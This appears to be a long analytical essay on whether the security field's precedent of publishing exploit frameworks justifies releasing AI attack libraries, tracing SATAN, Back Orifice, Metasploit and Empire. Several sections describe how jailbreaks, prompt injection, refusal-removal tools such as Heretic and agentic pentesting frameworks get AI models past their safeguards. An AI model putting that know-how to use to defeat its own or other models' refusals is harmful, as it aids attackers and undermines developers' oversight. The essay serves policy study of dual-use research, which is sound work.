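# Publishing Offensive Security Tools as a Precedent for Releasing AI Attack Libraries

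## What exploit frameworks and AI attack libraries are

Offensive security tools are programs that carry out the steps of an attack on a computer system, published so that other people can test systems with them. Penetration testers rely on them to find weaknesses in systems whose owners have given permission. Criminals use them too, because anyone can download them and run them without permission. The computer security field has long tolerated this on the grounds that defenders who have the attackers' tools find and repair weaknesses they would otherwise miss. This is the defender-benefit argument, which holds that publishing an attack tool prevents more harm than it causes.

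Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also published software for attacking AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these AI attack libraries send a model thousands of hostile inputs and record which ones work. Others remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Several of their developers justify publication much as the older toolmakers did. For example, Microsoft's AI red team wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it released its library, PyRIT, hoping other organisations would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

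### Attack tools in computer security

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that someone can exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. For example, a file server's software might fail to check whether a visitor has logged in. The security author Adam Shostack, in a draft he posted online for others to correct, distinguishes between the kinds of code someone might write for such a flaw. A proof of concept shows that an attacker could use the flaw, perhaps by fetching one harmless file. An exploit achieves something an attacker wants, such as running commands on the server. A weaponized exploit does this reliably enough for routine use. "Publishing an attack" can mean publishing any of these, and a proof of concept leaves a would-be attacker with more work to do.

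An exploit framework saves that work by collecting many exploits in one package and letting a user choose one, configure it and run it. The best known is Metasploit. *Offensive security tools 2025* (2025), a guide by the security vendor HackerTarget, reports that volunteers keep adding exploits for newly listed flaws to Metasploit and that attackers and defenders both use it. A command-and-control tool lets an operator who has already broken in direct the compromised machines remotely and move from one to the next. Cobalt Strike is a commercial example and Sliver is a free one. Sliver's developers meant it for security teams testing their own networks, but according to HackerTarget it has become a popular substitute for Cobalt Strike among malicious groups.

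The owner's permission makes an attack a penetration test. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes a test in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under set constraints. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*, says they use the tools and techniques an adversary might use. The survey *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists the usual stages: reconnaissance, scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, exploiting them, seeing how far the access reaches, and reporting.

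Suppose a hospital hires a tester and signs a document listing the machines she may attack. Her scan finds an appointments server running an old version of a program, with a flaw that the maker fixed a year ago. Her framework includes an exploit for that flaw. She selects it, enters the server's address and runs it, which lets her issue commands on the server. She uses a command-and-control tool to keep this access for a few days, to learn whether the hospital's staff notice her and whether she can reach patient records from there. Then she removes her software and writes her report. After the hospital installs the fix, she runs the same exploit again and it fails.

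An extortion gang could have used the same software to do everything the tester did up to the report. Defenders benefited at the end because a fix existed, the hospital could install it, and the tester could check that it had worked.

A red team does similar work with a broader scope. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, trace the term "red teaming" to warfare and describe it as people attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. They say that for language models it generally means interacting with a model to make it behave badly.

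### How a language model refuses, and how it fails

A language model produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. It learns to do this from a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, and stores what it learns in billions of numbers called parameters or weights. That writing includes dangerous material, so a company that releases a product containing such a model also releases the harmful capabilities that came with the data, as Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) point out in *PyRIT*.

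Developers therefore train the model further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training shifts the parameters towards the answers they prefer, including polite refusals of harmful requests. The model then tends to refuse such requests, but the training adds no code that checks each request against a list, and the knowledge behind a refused answer generally remains in the model. Many providers also use separate filters to inspect what users send and what the model returns.

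A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task formally. Given a model LLM, a harmful goal G and a function JUDGE that decides whether a response fulfils the goal, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

JUDGE is the awkward part, because somebody has to decide whether a paragraph of text counts as harmful, whereas the hospital's tester either can run commands on the server or cannot. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best, itself a language model, agreed 90.7% of the time. Even a correct verdict can mislead. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues,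 2026) cites earlier work which argues that a yes-or-no verdict overstates an attack's success when the model drops its refusal but offers little that would help anyone do harm. Claims about what jailbreak tools achieve, good or bad, are uncertain for the same reasons.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although the same software often covers both. The attacker puts instructions into what the model reads so that it follows them instead of those from the application's builder or user. The attacker may type the instructions directly or hide them in a web page or email that an assistant later processes for somebody else. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, trying to get around the developer's rules, whereas hidden prompt injection can make the user the victim, which is closer to an ordinary break-in. In Dark Reading's *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source*, Michael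 Bargury of the security firm Zenity said that anyone who can influence the data an AI system reads can take over the system this way.

A defender's options against either attack depend on where the model runs. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can retrain it, add a filter or close an account. Derczynski and colleagues observe that providers update live models, sometimes from one day to the next, so an attack prompt may soon stop working. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them privately. *The ATOM Report* (2026) applies this term, which is distinct from "open-source", to any model whose weights are available, whatever the licence and however little else the developer discloses. It counts more than 3 billion downloads (not users) of about 1,500 such models between November 2023 and March 2026. A developer can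 publish a better version, but as Maple and colleagues note, nobody can patch the existing copies centrally.

### Four kinds of tool for attacking models

Libraries that probe a model most closely resemble the older security tools. Garak, built by Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA and elsewhere, sends a chosen model up to thousands of prompts in a run and passes the replies to detectors that look for signs of failure. Its probes include jailbreaks, prompt injection, and attempts to elicit leaked training data, malware and abusive language, and its report lists the most successful probes first. They modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending them messages and analysing the replies. They also compare it with Metasploit, because outside contributors can add new attacks as they discover them.

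Microsoft's PyRIT does related work with more emphasis on long exchanges. It stores prompts, rewrites them in many ways, sends them to the target, scores the replies and keeps a record. It can also have one language model converse with another until the second complies. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team had used it in more than 100 operations. Both libraries have permissive licences (Apache 2.0 for garak, MIT for PyRIT) that don't restrict who can use them or whose model they can target.

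Benchmarks are standard tests that make results comparable, and for jailbreaks that means standardising the attacks or the attackers' goals. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 automated red-teaming methods on 33 models. JailbreakBench sets 100 kinds of misuse as goals and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much. It also keeps a public ranking of attacks and defences and a public store of the attack prompts. Chao and colleagues, who created it, acknowledge that many researchers hesitate to release such prompts because they could be misused. They published theirs so that others could reproduce the results and train models against the attacks, and they judged the net effect positive. In 2026, Maple and colleagues withheld their prompts, templates and code but kept the evidence for authorised reviewers. They worried about misuse, and also that developers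 might train a model to pass the published test without making it more resistant to attack. A benchmark can therefore exist without a public store of attacks, though its results are then harder for outsiders to check.

Collections of jailbreak prompts need no software because a reader can copy the text and paste it into a chatbot. Much of this material has circulated on social media and on sites that gathered users' contributions. One of these sites, Jailbreak Chat, has gone offline, but PyRIT includes templates from it, with Alex Albert's permission, and JailbreakBench also stores prompts from it. Collections, benchmarks and libraries therefore overlap, and closing one may remove very little from circulation.

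Refusal-removal tools modify an open-weight model to remove the refusals it learned in training, so users no longer need a jailbreak. They do not affect filters outside the model, but someone running a private copy need not install any. The most prominent of these tools is Heretic. The blog post *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) quotes its stated purpose as "fully automatic censorship removal".

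10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models from which someone had removed the safety training, and 12,360 repositories in all, including repackaged copies, blends and datasets. Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. The totals are approximate because 10a Labs found candidates by keyword, sorted them with a language model, and counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, but the jump after November 2025 is too large for these limitations to explain.

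### Attacking a model and attacking with a model

All four kinds of tool target AI models, whereas agentic offensive frameworks use AI models to attack ordinary computers. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, define these frameworks as systems in which one or more language models carry out or support offensive security work autonomously, and they examined 12 popular open-source examples. In a typical framework, a language model chooses the next step, and a separate environment carries it out with existing security programs, often those included in Kali Linux, an operating system for testers. The model then reads the result and decides again. Older automation could also combine scan results and map likely routes into a network, but it followed fixed rules under human supervision.

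ARTEX and Villager belong to this family. ARTEX's developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it that October after criminals had started using it. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* reports that Villager, a Chinese tool from 2025, pairs a DeepSeek model with the Kali programs.

Exploit frameworks and AI attack libraries are easy to confuse, and a useful way to tell them apart is by what a successful attack breaks. Labels are unreliable, since Dark Reading calls PyRIT an "AI penetration testing framework" and Shivam (2026), in *ARTEX explained*, uses the same words for ARTEX. PyRIT tests AI systems, while ARTEX tests any system with a network address, including those of banks and hospitals. Checking whether a tool contains a model does not separate the two families either, because PyRIT can use one model to attack another.

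The families are combined in practice. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it connects to outside ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, partly because these showed no visible guardrails when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. A model whose refusals have been removed would be an obvious choice to use in the same way. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and 16% of them were cybersecurity tools.

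The publication debate still has to treat the two kinds of tool separately. An agentic framework attacks the same servers and programs as Metasploit, through flaws that are often patchable, so the security precedent applies to it almost directly. The differences are how much of the tester's skill and time the software replaces and whether defenders can still fix the flaws fast enough.

AI attack libraries raise a different difficulty because there may be no equivalent to the hospital's last step. A company that rents a hosted model and finds a jailbreak with garak can add its own filter or report the problem, but only the provider can retrain the model. If the model is open-weight, even a good repair reaches only those who choose to download it. With a refusal-removal tool, it is unclear what a repair would be, since the user deliberately altered a private copy and is content with the result.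 Developers might learn from such tools how to build refusals that are harder to remove, though this benefit would be slower and less certain.

The Microsoft team, explaining its release of PyRIT, repeats the remark that a more powerful tool can do more good and more damage. That is true of both Metasploit and Heretic, but it doesn't settle whether releasing either is justified. People tolerate exploit frameworks because defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses. Does that reason also justify releasing software whose purpose is to make AI models fail?

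## How the security field came to accept public attack tools

Security professionals did not always accept that reason in their own field. When two researchers released a free program for finding weak points in networks in 1995, one of them lost his job over it. In 2009 a security company bought the best-known collection of working exploits and made its founder an executive. The arguments for publishing hardly changed between those years, but the number of people who earned a living with attack tools grew.

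### SATAN

Dan Farmer worked in the early 1990s at CERT, an emergency response centre set up after the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988. Universities, companies and governments reported break-ins to it, but Farmer recalled in Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014) that he could find nobody with information about how intruders got in. He moved to the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where his job let him attack thousands of the company's own machines. One winter, after asking permission, he broke into the workstations of the chief executive and all but one of the 50 vice-presidents.

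He wrote up his methods with Wietse Venema, a programmer at Eindhoven University of Technology, and posted the paper to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, on 2 December 1993. *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* (Farmer and Venema, 1993) followed an imaginary intruder step by step and gave defences against each attack. Farmer and Venema argued that administrators often knew only about the most trivial attacks and so could not judge how much protection they needed. They also announced SATAN, a program that would automate much of the search for weaknesses, and promised to give it away.

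SATAN examined machines over a network, listed their weaknesses and explained how to fix each one. *Summary* (Dietz, 1995) collected messages about it for fellow administrators, including several from Venema. Venema wrote that SATAN reported flaws without exploiting them, and that he and Farmer had not built the fourth and most aggressive level, which would have broken into systems. He said they had more intrusive tools of their own but did not intend to release them. The first famous case of open publication was therefore a scanner whose developers deliberately withheld the exploits.

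That did little to calm the press. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quoted a trade newspaper that compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". He explained that the flaws were all public already, but that in practice only dedicated administrators had known where to find them. CERT published its advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), on 3 April, two days before the release. CERT told administrators that the flaws were not new, but that an easy tool for locating them raised the threat to any site that had not fixed them, and that someone might add code to break in.

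In *Philosophical Musings*, a page of SATAN's documentation, Farmer and Venema explained why they would not limit the program to trustworthy people. They wrote that attempts to restrict security tools had usually made things worse, because the "undesirable" people got them anyway while people with a legitimate need went without. Four weeks before the release, Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival scanner called ISS, pointed to an old copy of SATAN on a public file server. This leak supports the first half of their claim, but we can't infer much from it about how many honest users a restricted release would have shut out.

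SATAN came out in stages in 1995. Selected experts received it on 24 February, a larger group of major sites received it on 15 March, along with public documentation, and everyone else could download it on 5 April. CERT used its early copy to tell administrators what to fix before the public release.

Farmer had meanwhile become head of security at Silicon Graphics. Brown reported that the company fired him when he made his plans known. Farmer later said he chose to leave after a vice-president and some lawyers told him his other options were to give SATAN only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, or not release it at all.

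Two days after SATAN's release, the US Energy Department's incident team had a free program, Courtney, that detected its scans. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995) announced Courtney, warned that the safety of any system depended on who ran SATAN on it first, and admitted that some of the flaws SATAN scanned for still had no satisfactory solution. Klaus told the security mailing list Bugtraq that a few sites would suffer but that the media had exaggerated the danger. Farmer remarked in 2014 that the internet had survived, though that is weak evidence that the release did little harm. By June 1998 O'Reilly was selling *Protecting Networks with SATAN* (1998), a guide that presented the program as a powerful aid for administrators.

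### Back Orifice

The Cult of the Dead Cow, a group of American hackers, asked for much more tolerance. Its program Back Orifice let a person control someone else's Windows 95 or 98 computer over a network, record what the owner typed and capture images from the screen. In the group's press release of 21 July 1998, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network?*, the program's creator named technical support and employee monitoring as its legitimate uses. The group also boasted in the release that Back Orifice hid itself from the list of running tasks and that a user could attach it to any other Windows program, two features that technical support rarely requires.

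Cult of the Dead Cow announced Back Orifice on 21 July 1998, which Microsoft's *Information on the "Back Orifice" Program* (1998) mistakenly gives as the release date. The conference archive InfoconDB lists the presentation on 1 August at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, and Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) dated the release to 3 August. The group claimed at least 35,000 downloads by the end of 7 August.

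Microsoft told customers that Back Orifice exploited no flaw in Windows and that somebody had to install it, either deliberately or after being tricked. The group agreed that it used only documented Windows functions, and argued that this was the scandal. Windows 95 and 98 stored passwords where an ordinary program could read them, and gave users no way to limit what a running program did. Unlike the hospital's outdated server, Windows could not be fixed with a patch, because the complaint was about its design, so most of the immediate defence had to come from caution, firewalls and detection.

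Cult of the Dead Cow wanted to make Microsoft pay closer attention to security, according to a New York Times report archived by the University of Fribourg. In its *Morality Alert* of 6 August, the group asked outright whether releasing the program had been immoral. It answered mostly by attacking Microsoft's dealings with China and left the verdict to "history and human conscience". The statement did not discuss people whose computers strangers might take over.

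Three days after Back Orifice came out, ISS, the company behind Klaus's scanner, published *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998), an alert telling administrators how to detect it. By 10 September, ISS's *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998) had reported a rise in compromised machines and more than fifty emails from people asking for help with Back Orifice or NetBus, a similar program. Someone was also distributing a fake detector that was really Back Orifice. ISS sold detection software and so had an interest in raising alarm, but its report is still more direct evidence of harm than SATAN's critics produced. It is harder to tell how much of the harm came from the release of Back Orifice, because NetBus was already available, though ISS wrote that hackers had only recently begun using it widely. Publicity for Back Orifice may have taught people to use NetBus, or some of the victims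 might have been attacked anyway.

In ESJ's *Remote Administrative Command GUI Wreaks Havoc on Windows* (1998), one administrator also worried that any employee who had heard of Back Orifice could "test" it on the company network. When the group prepared a new version the following summer, Microsoft (1999) said it was working in advance with makers of anti-virus and intrusion-detection products. Microsoft still did not approve of publishing such tools, but it now had a routine for responding to them.

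### Metasploit and Kali Linux

HD Moore's Metasploit contained working exploits, which Farmer and Venema had left out of SATAN. According to Moore's *Metasploit and Money* (2010), version 1.0 dates from October 2003 and had 11 exploits. Moore had spent six months studying the exploit code that people posted online and concluded that most of it was useless to professionals, because it often relied on fixed values and omitted details testers needed to adapt it to other machines. Metasploit gave exploits a common form, which was useful to both testers and criminals because they could reuse the exploits against different targets.

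Moore recalled in Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019) that people did not consider the tool safe to use, and that many thought using it should be illegal. By his own account in *Microsoft tried to get me fired weekly*, published by runZero, a company he later founded, Microsoft called his employer every week to try to get him fired. He says the calls made him want to keep releasing exploits for unpatched flaws "until it got normal".

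His reasons were partly practical. In InformationWeek's *Q&A*, he said that without exploit code, penetration testers could not do their jobs, developers of intrusion-detection systems could not write reliable signatures, and administrators had to trust that a patch had worked. In Dark Reading's *HD Moore Unplugged*, he said he also wanted administrators who were not exploit experts to be able to judge whether a flaw needed patching. He also had a political reason. On The Decibel Podcast, he said that vendors wanted to set the rules, including a rule against sharing exploits, and that wide publication was the only way to make them take security seriously, because their customers otherwise had no power over them.

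The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit on 20 October 2009 (Rapid7, 2014). Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* (2009) named Moore as Rapid7's chief security officer and reported an initial team of five researchers for the open-source project, with commercial products to follow. A contributor to the Metasploit mailing list disliked the idea of working for free for a private company. Rapid7's product manager replied that the licence had always let any company take the code and give nothing back, whereas Rapid7 would contribute. SC Magazine's *Rapid7 buys Metasploit, remains committed to open source* quoted the chief executive's promise to maintain the free framework and speed up its development. Rapid7 counted 17 contributors to the code in 2009 and about 150 in 2014.

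Silicon Graphics had wanted to own SATAN or be rid of it. Rapid7 could leave Metasploit free and still profit by selling paid products to its users.

Kali Linux, an operating system for testers, extended this arrangement. Like its predecessor, BackTrack, it came with hundreds of existing security programs. Patrick Fussell, who runs attack simulations for IBM, writes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that it let anyone set up an attacker's machine in an afternoon, without hours of searching the web for code. Since most of the programs were already public, the objection to Kali is a purer version of CERT's objection to SATAN, that convenience puts known techniques within reach of less capable people. Offensive Security, which released Kali in 2013, made its money from training penetration testers, and the toolkit served its students. Kali has since become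 standard equipment well beyond the company's courses.

### Rules and customs

Among the norms that developed around publishing attack tools, only the requirement to get the owner's permission had much force. Farmer and Venema warned readers in 1993 that testing other people's machines without authorisation could lead to legal action. But this duty fell on whoever ran the tool, and the publisher had no obligation to find out who that was. SATAN included settings that limited a scan to chosen machines or excluded others, but the user decided whether to apply them. CERT also worried about accidents, since users could easily probe a neighbour's systems unintentionally.

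Notifying the vendor before publishing was customary. Moore said in the InformationWeek interview that each Metasploit contributor decided when to release an exploit. He typically waited for a patch himself, but made exceptions for slow vendors. After he joined Rapid7, he described a more formal timetable in Koziol's *HD Moore on Security*. The company told the vendor first and CERT 15 days later, and CERT published after another 45 days. Moore then usually waited 30 more days "as a courtesy" before adding the exploit to Metasploit, about 90 days after the private report.

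*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how researchers turned this custom into published deadlines after some vendors used the researchers' patience to delay fixes indefinitely and some threatened to sue. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now allows 90 days for a fix and another 30 before it publishes details. It allows seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. These deadlines pressure vendors because researchers can carry out the threat to publish. Researchers are bound only by their employer's policy or their own promise, and some still publish with no notice. The Cult of the Dead Cow considered its advance press releases sufficient warning to Microsoft.

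Detection rules usually came from someone other than the person who released the tool. The Energy Department's team wrote Courtney, and ISS worked out how to detect Back Orifice. Fussell describes the same pattern for later techniques, with one person explaining an attack, another building the tool, and a third developing ways to detect it. This worked as long as someone took on the third role, but the first two people had no obligation to wait for that.

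The arrangement depended on credit because many contributors were unpaid. Happe and Cito note that hackers often get no money for finding a flaw and are motivated partly by prestige. Fussell describes an "unspoken contract" under which anyone who learned from the community contributed something back. Metasploit's new owner pointed out that the software's licence did not require this.

### A profession that needs the tools

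Professional rewards helped sustain these customs, and Farmer's career shows how early they appeared. He wrote COPS, a free tool for checking a computer's security, as a student at Purdue in about 1989, when he could find only one book on the subject. He presented it at a conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, and CERT then offered him a job. DEF CON later gave such work a larger and rowdier audience, and the Cult of the Dead Cow timed its release for the conference.

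Training gave newcomers a legal way to enter the field. Offensive Security's best-known certificate, the OSCP, requires candidates to break into machines on a private network within about a day. Employers who ask for such a certificate want people who can use public attack tools, so they have little reason to want those tools withdrawn. Neither do testers, their clients, or companies such as Rapid7 that sell products built around the tools.

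Once penetration testing became a paid profession, people arguing that public attack tools help defenders could point to a large, identifiable group who used the tools with permission and would clearly lose if they disappeared. Farmer and Venema had no such group to point to in 1995. Testers who say they need Metasploit are probably right, but they also have a financial interest in keeping it available. The norm became settled partly because the people who benefited from it were organised and the people harmed by the tools were scattered.

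The norm of publishing attack tools may already be weakening. Fussell thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm. But he now expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, because AI companies train models on public research and those models then help unskilled attackers apply it. He points out that this move would also keep professionals' techniques effective for longer, which suits firms like his.

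### What exists for attacks on AI models

Some of the same institutions have formed around AI. Microsoft and other developers pay red teams to attack their models, and companies that build products on someone else's model have reason to use libraries such as garak. DEF CON has hosted public attempts to break chatbots with the developers' cooperation, and training companies sell courses. People who write jailbreaks get credit much as exploit writers did, through acknowledgements and public rankings of jailbreaks.

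Penetration testers rarely work for the company that wrote the software they attack, so they depend on tools that outsiders publish. Much of the deepest testing of AI models, by contrast, happens inside the companies that train them, where staff can build private tools and try them on models nobody else can access. Those teams might benefit from outside ideas, but they could keep working without public attack libraries. Startups, universities and companies that rent models have a stronger case for needing those libraries.

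Academic custom also matters more here, and academics have different reasons for publishing. Happe and Cito reviewed 15 research prototypes that used language models to attack computer systems. These belong with the agentic frameworks, but their developers faced the same choice about whether to publish. Ten of the prototypes were public. The researchers most often said they wanted to help defenders prepare, and some also argued that other scientists must be able to reproduce their results. Reproducibility is a good reason to share code with other scientists, but it doesn't show that sharing makes systems safer. Only three papers gave concrete advice on detection or repair, so the defence is still left to others, as it was with earlier tools.

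The customs about permission and notice suit hosted models, whose providers can authorise testing and act on a report before the details are published. They suit open-weight models less well. Someone who has downloaded one can attack that copy without touching anybody else's computer, so there is no system owner to ask, and notifying the developer helps only with the next version. Refusal-removal tools fit these customs least well, although penetration testers may well want a model that doesn't refuse their questions, which is a professional use of a kind.

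## The defender-benefit argument, premise by premise

In December 2019, BC Security released version 3.0 of Empire, a free tool for controlling compromised Windows computers through PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. The firm predicted that state-backed hackers, malware writers and red teams would all keep using Empire. Richard Bejtlich, former chief security officer of the incident-response company Mandiant, asked on Twitter why, in that case, BC Security was improving the tool.

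Andrew Thompson, who worked for Mandiant, had been making a similar complaint about the free release of attack tools. Some of his critics replied that the field had solved this problem long ago, according to daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*. Professional habit had settled it, as the success of Metasploit and Kali shows, but the habit depended on several claims that people rarely stated together. Put in order, the defender-benefit argument has four premises:

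1. Defenders need working attacks, not just descriptions of attacks.
2. Open publication is what gets working attacks to defenders.
3. Attackers would have equivalent means anyway.
4. Defenders turn a published tool into fixes faster than attackers turn it into harm.

The conclusion is that publishing the tool lowers total harm.

Premises 1 and 2 establish that publication has a benefit, and premises 3 and 4 limit its harm. Premise 3 determines how much the argument depends on premise 4. If attackers already had everything a tool offers, publishing it would add no harm, and even a slow benefit to defenders would be a gain. If they had nothing like it, all the harm done with the tool would be counterfactual, meaning it would not have happened without publication, and the argument would depend almost entirely on how quickly and widely defenders respond.

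### Do defenders need working attacks?

Hospital managers may take a threat more seriously if they watch someone use a working attack to read the hospital's records than if they read a warning that its appointments server may be at risk. Amit Serper, a security researcher, told Bejtlich that a red team exists to improve the blue team, the staff who defend the same organisation. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, had been about to reply that red teams use tools like Empire to convince blue teams to take a threat seriously. He thought an attack tool could help defenders by raising awareness and by letting them practise against realistic attacks that do no damage.

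Working attacks can also settle disputes with a manufacturer, because a company can dismiss a theoretical weakness much more easily than a demonstration on its own product. *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes ethical hacking as a "counter proof to corporate claims of security".

But some defensive jobs need much less than a working attack. *Utilitarian Nightmare* (Caudill, 2020) lists questions for researchers to ask before releasing a tool, including whether users could tell without it that a flaw affected them, and whether there is a way to protect users without giving attackers full information. A server's version number is often enough to show that it needs a patch. SATAN found weak points without breaking in through them. Fang and colleagues, quoted by Happe and Cito, built AI agents that could hack websites and then withheld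 the detailed steps. They said it was common in traditional security to describe a method without releasing the code, so that others had time to put protections in place.

Empire is a harder case for these critics because it mostly abuses legitimate features of Windows. An administrator can't tell from a version number whether the company's monitoring would notice an intruder using PowerShell this way. The practical test is to act like the intruder and see whether an alarm goes off. nexus-decode's *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* defends these programs as a way to find and confirm both bad configurations and gaps in detection. The premise is therefore strong for a team testing its alarms or its response, but weaker for one that only needs a list of machines to patch.

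### Does open publication get the attacks to them?

Thompson agreed that offensive tools help defenders, but in a message that Miessler quotes, he said that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it". Another critic, Michael Yip, compared the field with the defence industry, which innovates without sharing its work with the adversary. His message appears in the notes to the podcast episode *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), which collect posts from both sides.

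The best reason for open publication is that nobody has a list of all the defenders. A restricted release reaches people its publisher knows or can check, and may miss a school's only administrator or a student in a poor country. scriptjunkie's *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019) outlines arguments on both sides, including that people with few advantages learn from shared code and can prove their skill by releasing their own. If releases were restricted, the industry would lose some of these recruits.

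Daniel-infosec accepted that restricting tools would keep people out and did not think this was always bad. He wrote that anyone can set up as an offensive security professional, and that clients would benefit from some assurance of competence. He suggested that the field might treat its tools as medicine treats drugs, with some available over the counter and others reserved for people with proven technical and ethical ability. Somebody would still have to check who qualifies, and they might favour large firms.

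Defenders of open release answered that restrictions fail in practice. Cobalt Strike's maker vets its buyers, yet nexus-decode claimed that most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet ran cracked copies. The same blogger pointed to the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the best-funded and most secretive organisations in the field. The outline by scriptjunkie includes much the same objection that Farmer and Venema raised in 1995, that a ban would restrict only defenders.

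These examples show that restricted tools leak, but not how a leaky restriction compares with no restriction. A cracked copy reaches criminals who look for it, perhaps after a delay and with the risk that somebody has tampered with it, whereas a free tool is available to everyone on the first day. We also can't infer from the number of cracked servers how many more criminals would have used Cobalt Strike if it had been free from the start. Professionals also don't seem to need everything to be public. The nexus-decode essay admits that most red teams its writer knew kept their tools private to make them last longer, and that they published techniques mainly to educate people.

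Private delivery might work especially well for software vendors. A company that makes an operating system or an anti-virus program can protect millions of customers after learning about one technique, and there are few enough such companies to tell them individually. One objection is that vendors can be slow to act, as Moore found. A participant in the Empire quarrel who thought limited release was sometimes right also said that vendors had repeatedly changed only after somebody published something.

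The standard example is Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords and similar secrets from the memory of a Windows computer. Scriptjunkie's outline credits it with prompting Microsoft to protect the processes that hold those secrets and later to add Credential Guard, which isolates them. According to nexus-decode, Mimikatz's developer published it after intelligence agents stole it from him at a conference in Russia, and many defensive products can now counter it well. If that history is right, he released something that at least one hostile group already had, which makes Mimikatz an unusually favourable case for publication. Its release also put pressure on Microsoft that a private report might not have, and Microsoft was able to change the product.

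### Would attackers have equivalent means anyway?

Serper also used this premise in his message to Bejtlich, writing that if the most capable groups could not use Empire, they would create something unknown for themselves, as they often do. Happe and Cito cite a related argument that criminals can buy on black markets what a restriction denies to law-abiding users.

Bejtlich replied in *Security community tools help intruders* that the security industry had spent a decade urging defenders to make intrusions more expensive. Meanwhile, penetration testers and researchers had done much of the tool development that intruders once had to pay for, and had given away the results. Yip made the same complaint more sharply, asking whether people were really justifying "lowering the R&D cost of the adversary" as a way to attract talent to defence.

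Bejtlich also doubted that the toolmakers were only recreating what leading attackers already had. He argued that by 2019 public researchers were at least as capable as most top groups. Black Hat's *Understanding and Disrupting Offensive Innovations* (2020), a summary of a webinar held with a security vendor, likewise attributed recent advances in attack largely to researchers and businesses rather than criminals. Bejtlich noted that when investigators find a leading group using a public tool, they can't be sure whether the group set aside a tool of its own or never had one. Judging how much harm publishing the tool added requires knowing which is true, and the evidence left by an intrusion will rarely show it.

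Daniel-infosec thought the best argument on the other side was that criminals would develop their own tools. He agreed that they would, but pointed out that having to do so would use up some of their limited time and money, since a gang that spends months writing software can't spend those months on something else. Premise 3 is therefore true only if the attackers' alternatives match published tools in cost and timing as well as in function.

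The number of attackers matters too. Bejtlich observed that the leading groups are few and do not target everyone. Once a researcher publishes a tool as good as theirs, even the least capable criminals can use it against anyone. Serper may be right about the groups that would build something else, but his reply doesn't apply to criminals who couldn't.

Toolmakers have a better response. Security companies can study public tools and write detection rules for them, so an intruder who uses one without modifying it is more likely to get caught. A hacker known as ippsec asked what chance people who can't detect open-source tools would have against private ones. Bejtlich pointed out that public tools also make intruders harder to identify, because a tool that only one group uses is a much stronger clue than one that anyone can download. Nexus-decode accepted this drawback and said investigators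 would have to use other clues.

However, a public tool's developers partly determine how easy it is to detect. Empire 3.0 added new ways to evade Microsoft's anti-virus software, bypass a Windows check on scripts, and vary the fingerprint of its network connections. These features let a red team test defenses against a careful intruder, but they also reduce the advantage defenders were supposed to get from knowing the tool.

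### What AI does to the delay

In his essay for IBM, Fussell writes that defenders used to have time to protect themselves after a researcher published a technique. Six years ago, an inexperienced attacker still had to study the description, set up a laboratory, work through failures and practise. Now, he writes, someone with "a half decent model and a bit of patience" can assemble attacks that once required years of experience.

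Fussell offers this as a practitioner's judgement and does not measure the delay before or after AI. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* supports the general direction. It argues that AI reduces the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws, though it expects the most skilled attackers to keep an advantage for now. Neither essay establishes how much the delay has shrunk. The reduction probably varies a good deal, since a model needs less help with a common technique than with one that depends on unusual equipment or private knowledge of a target.

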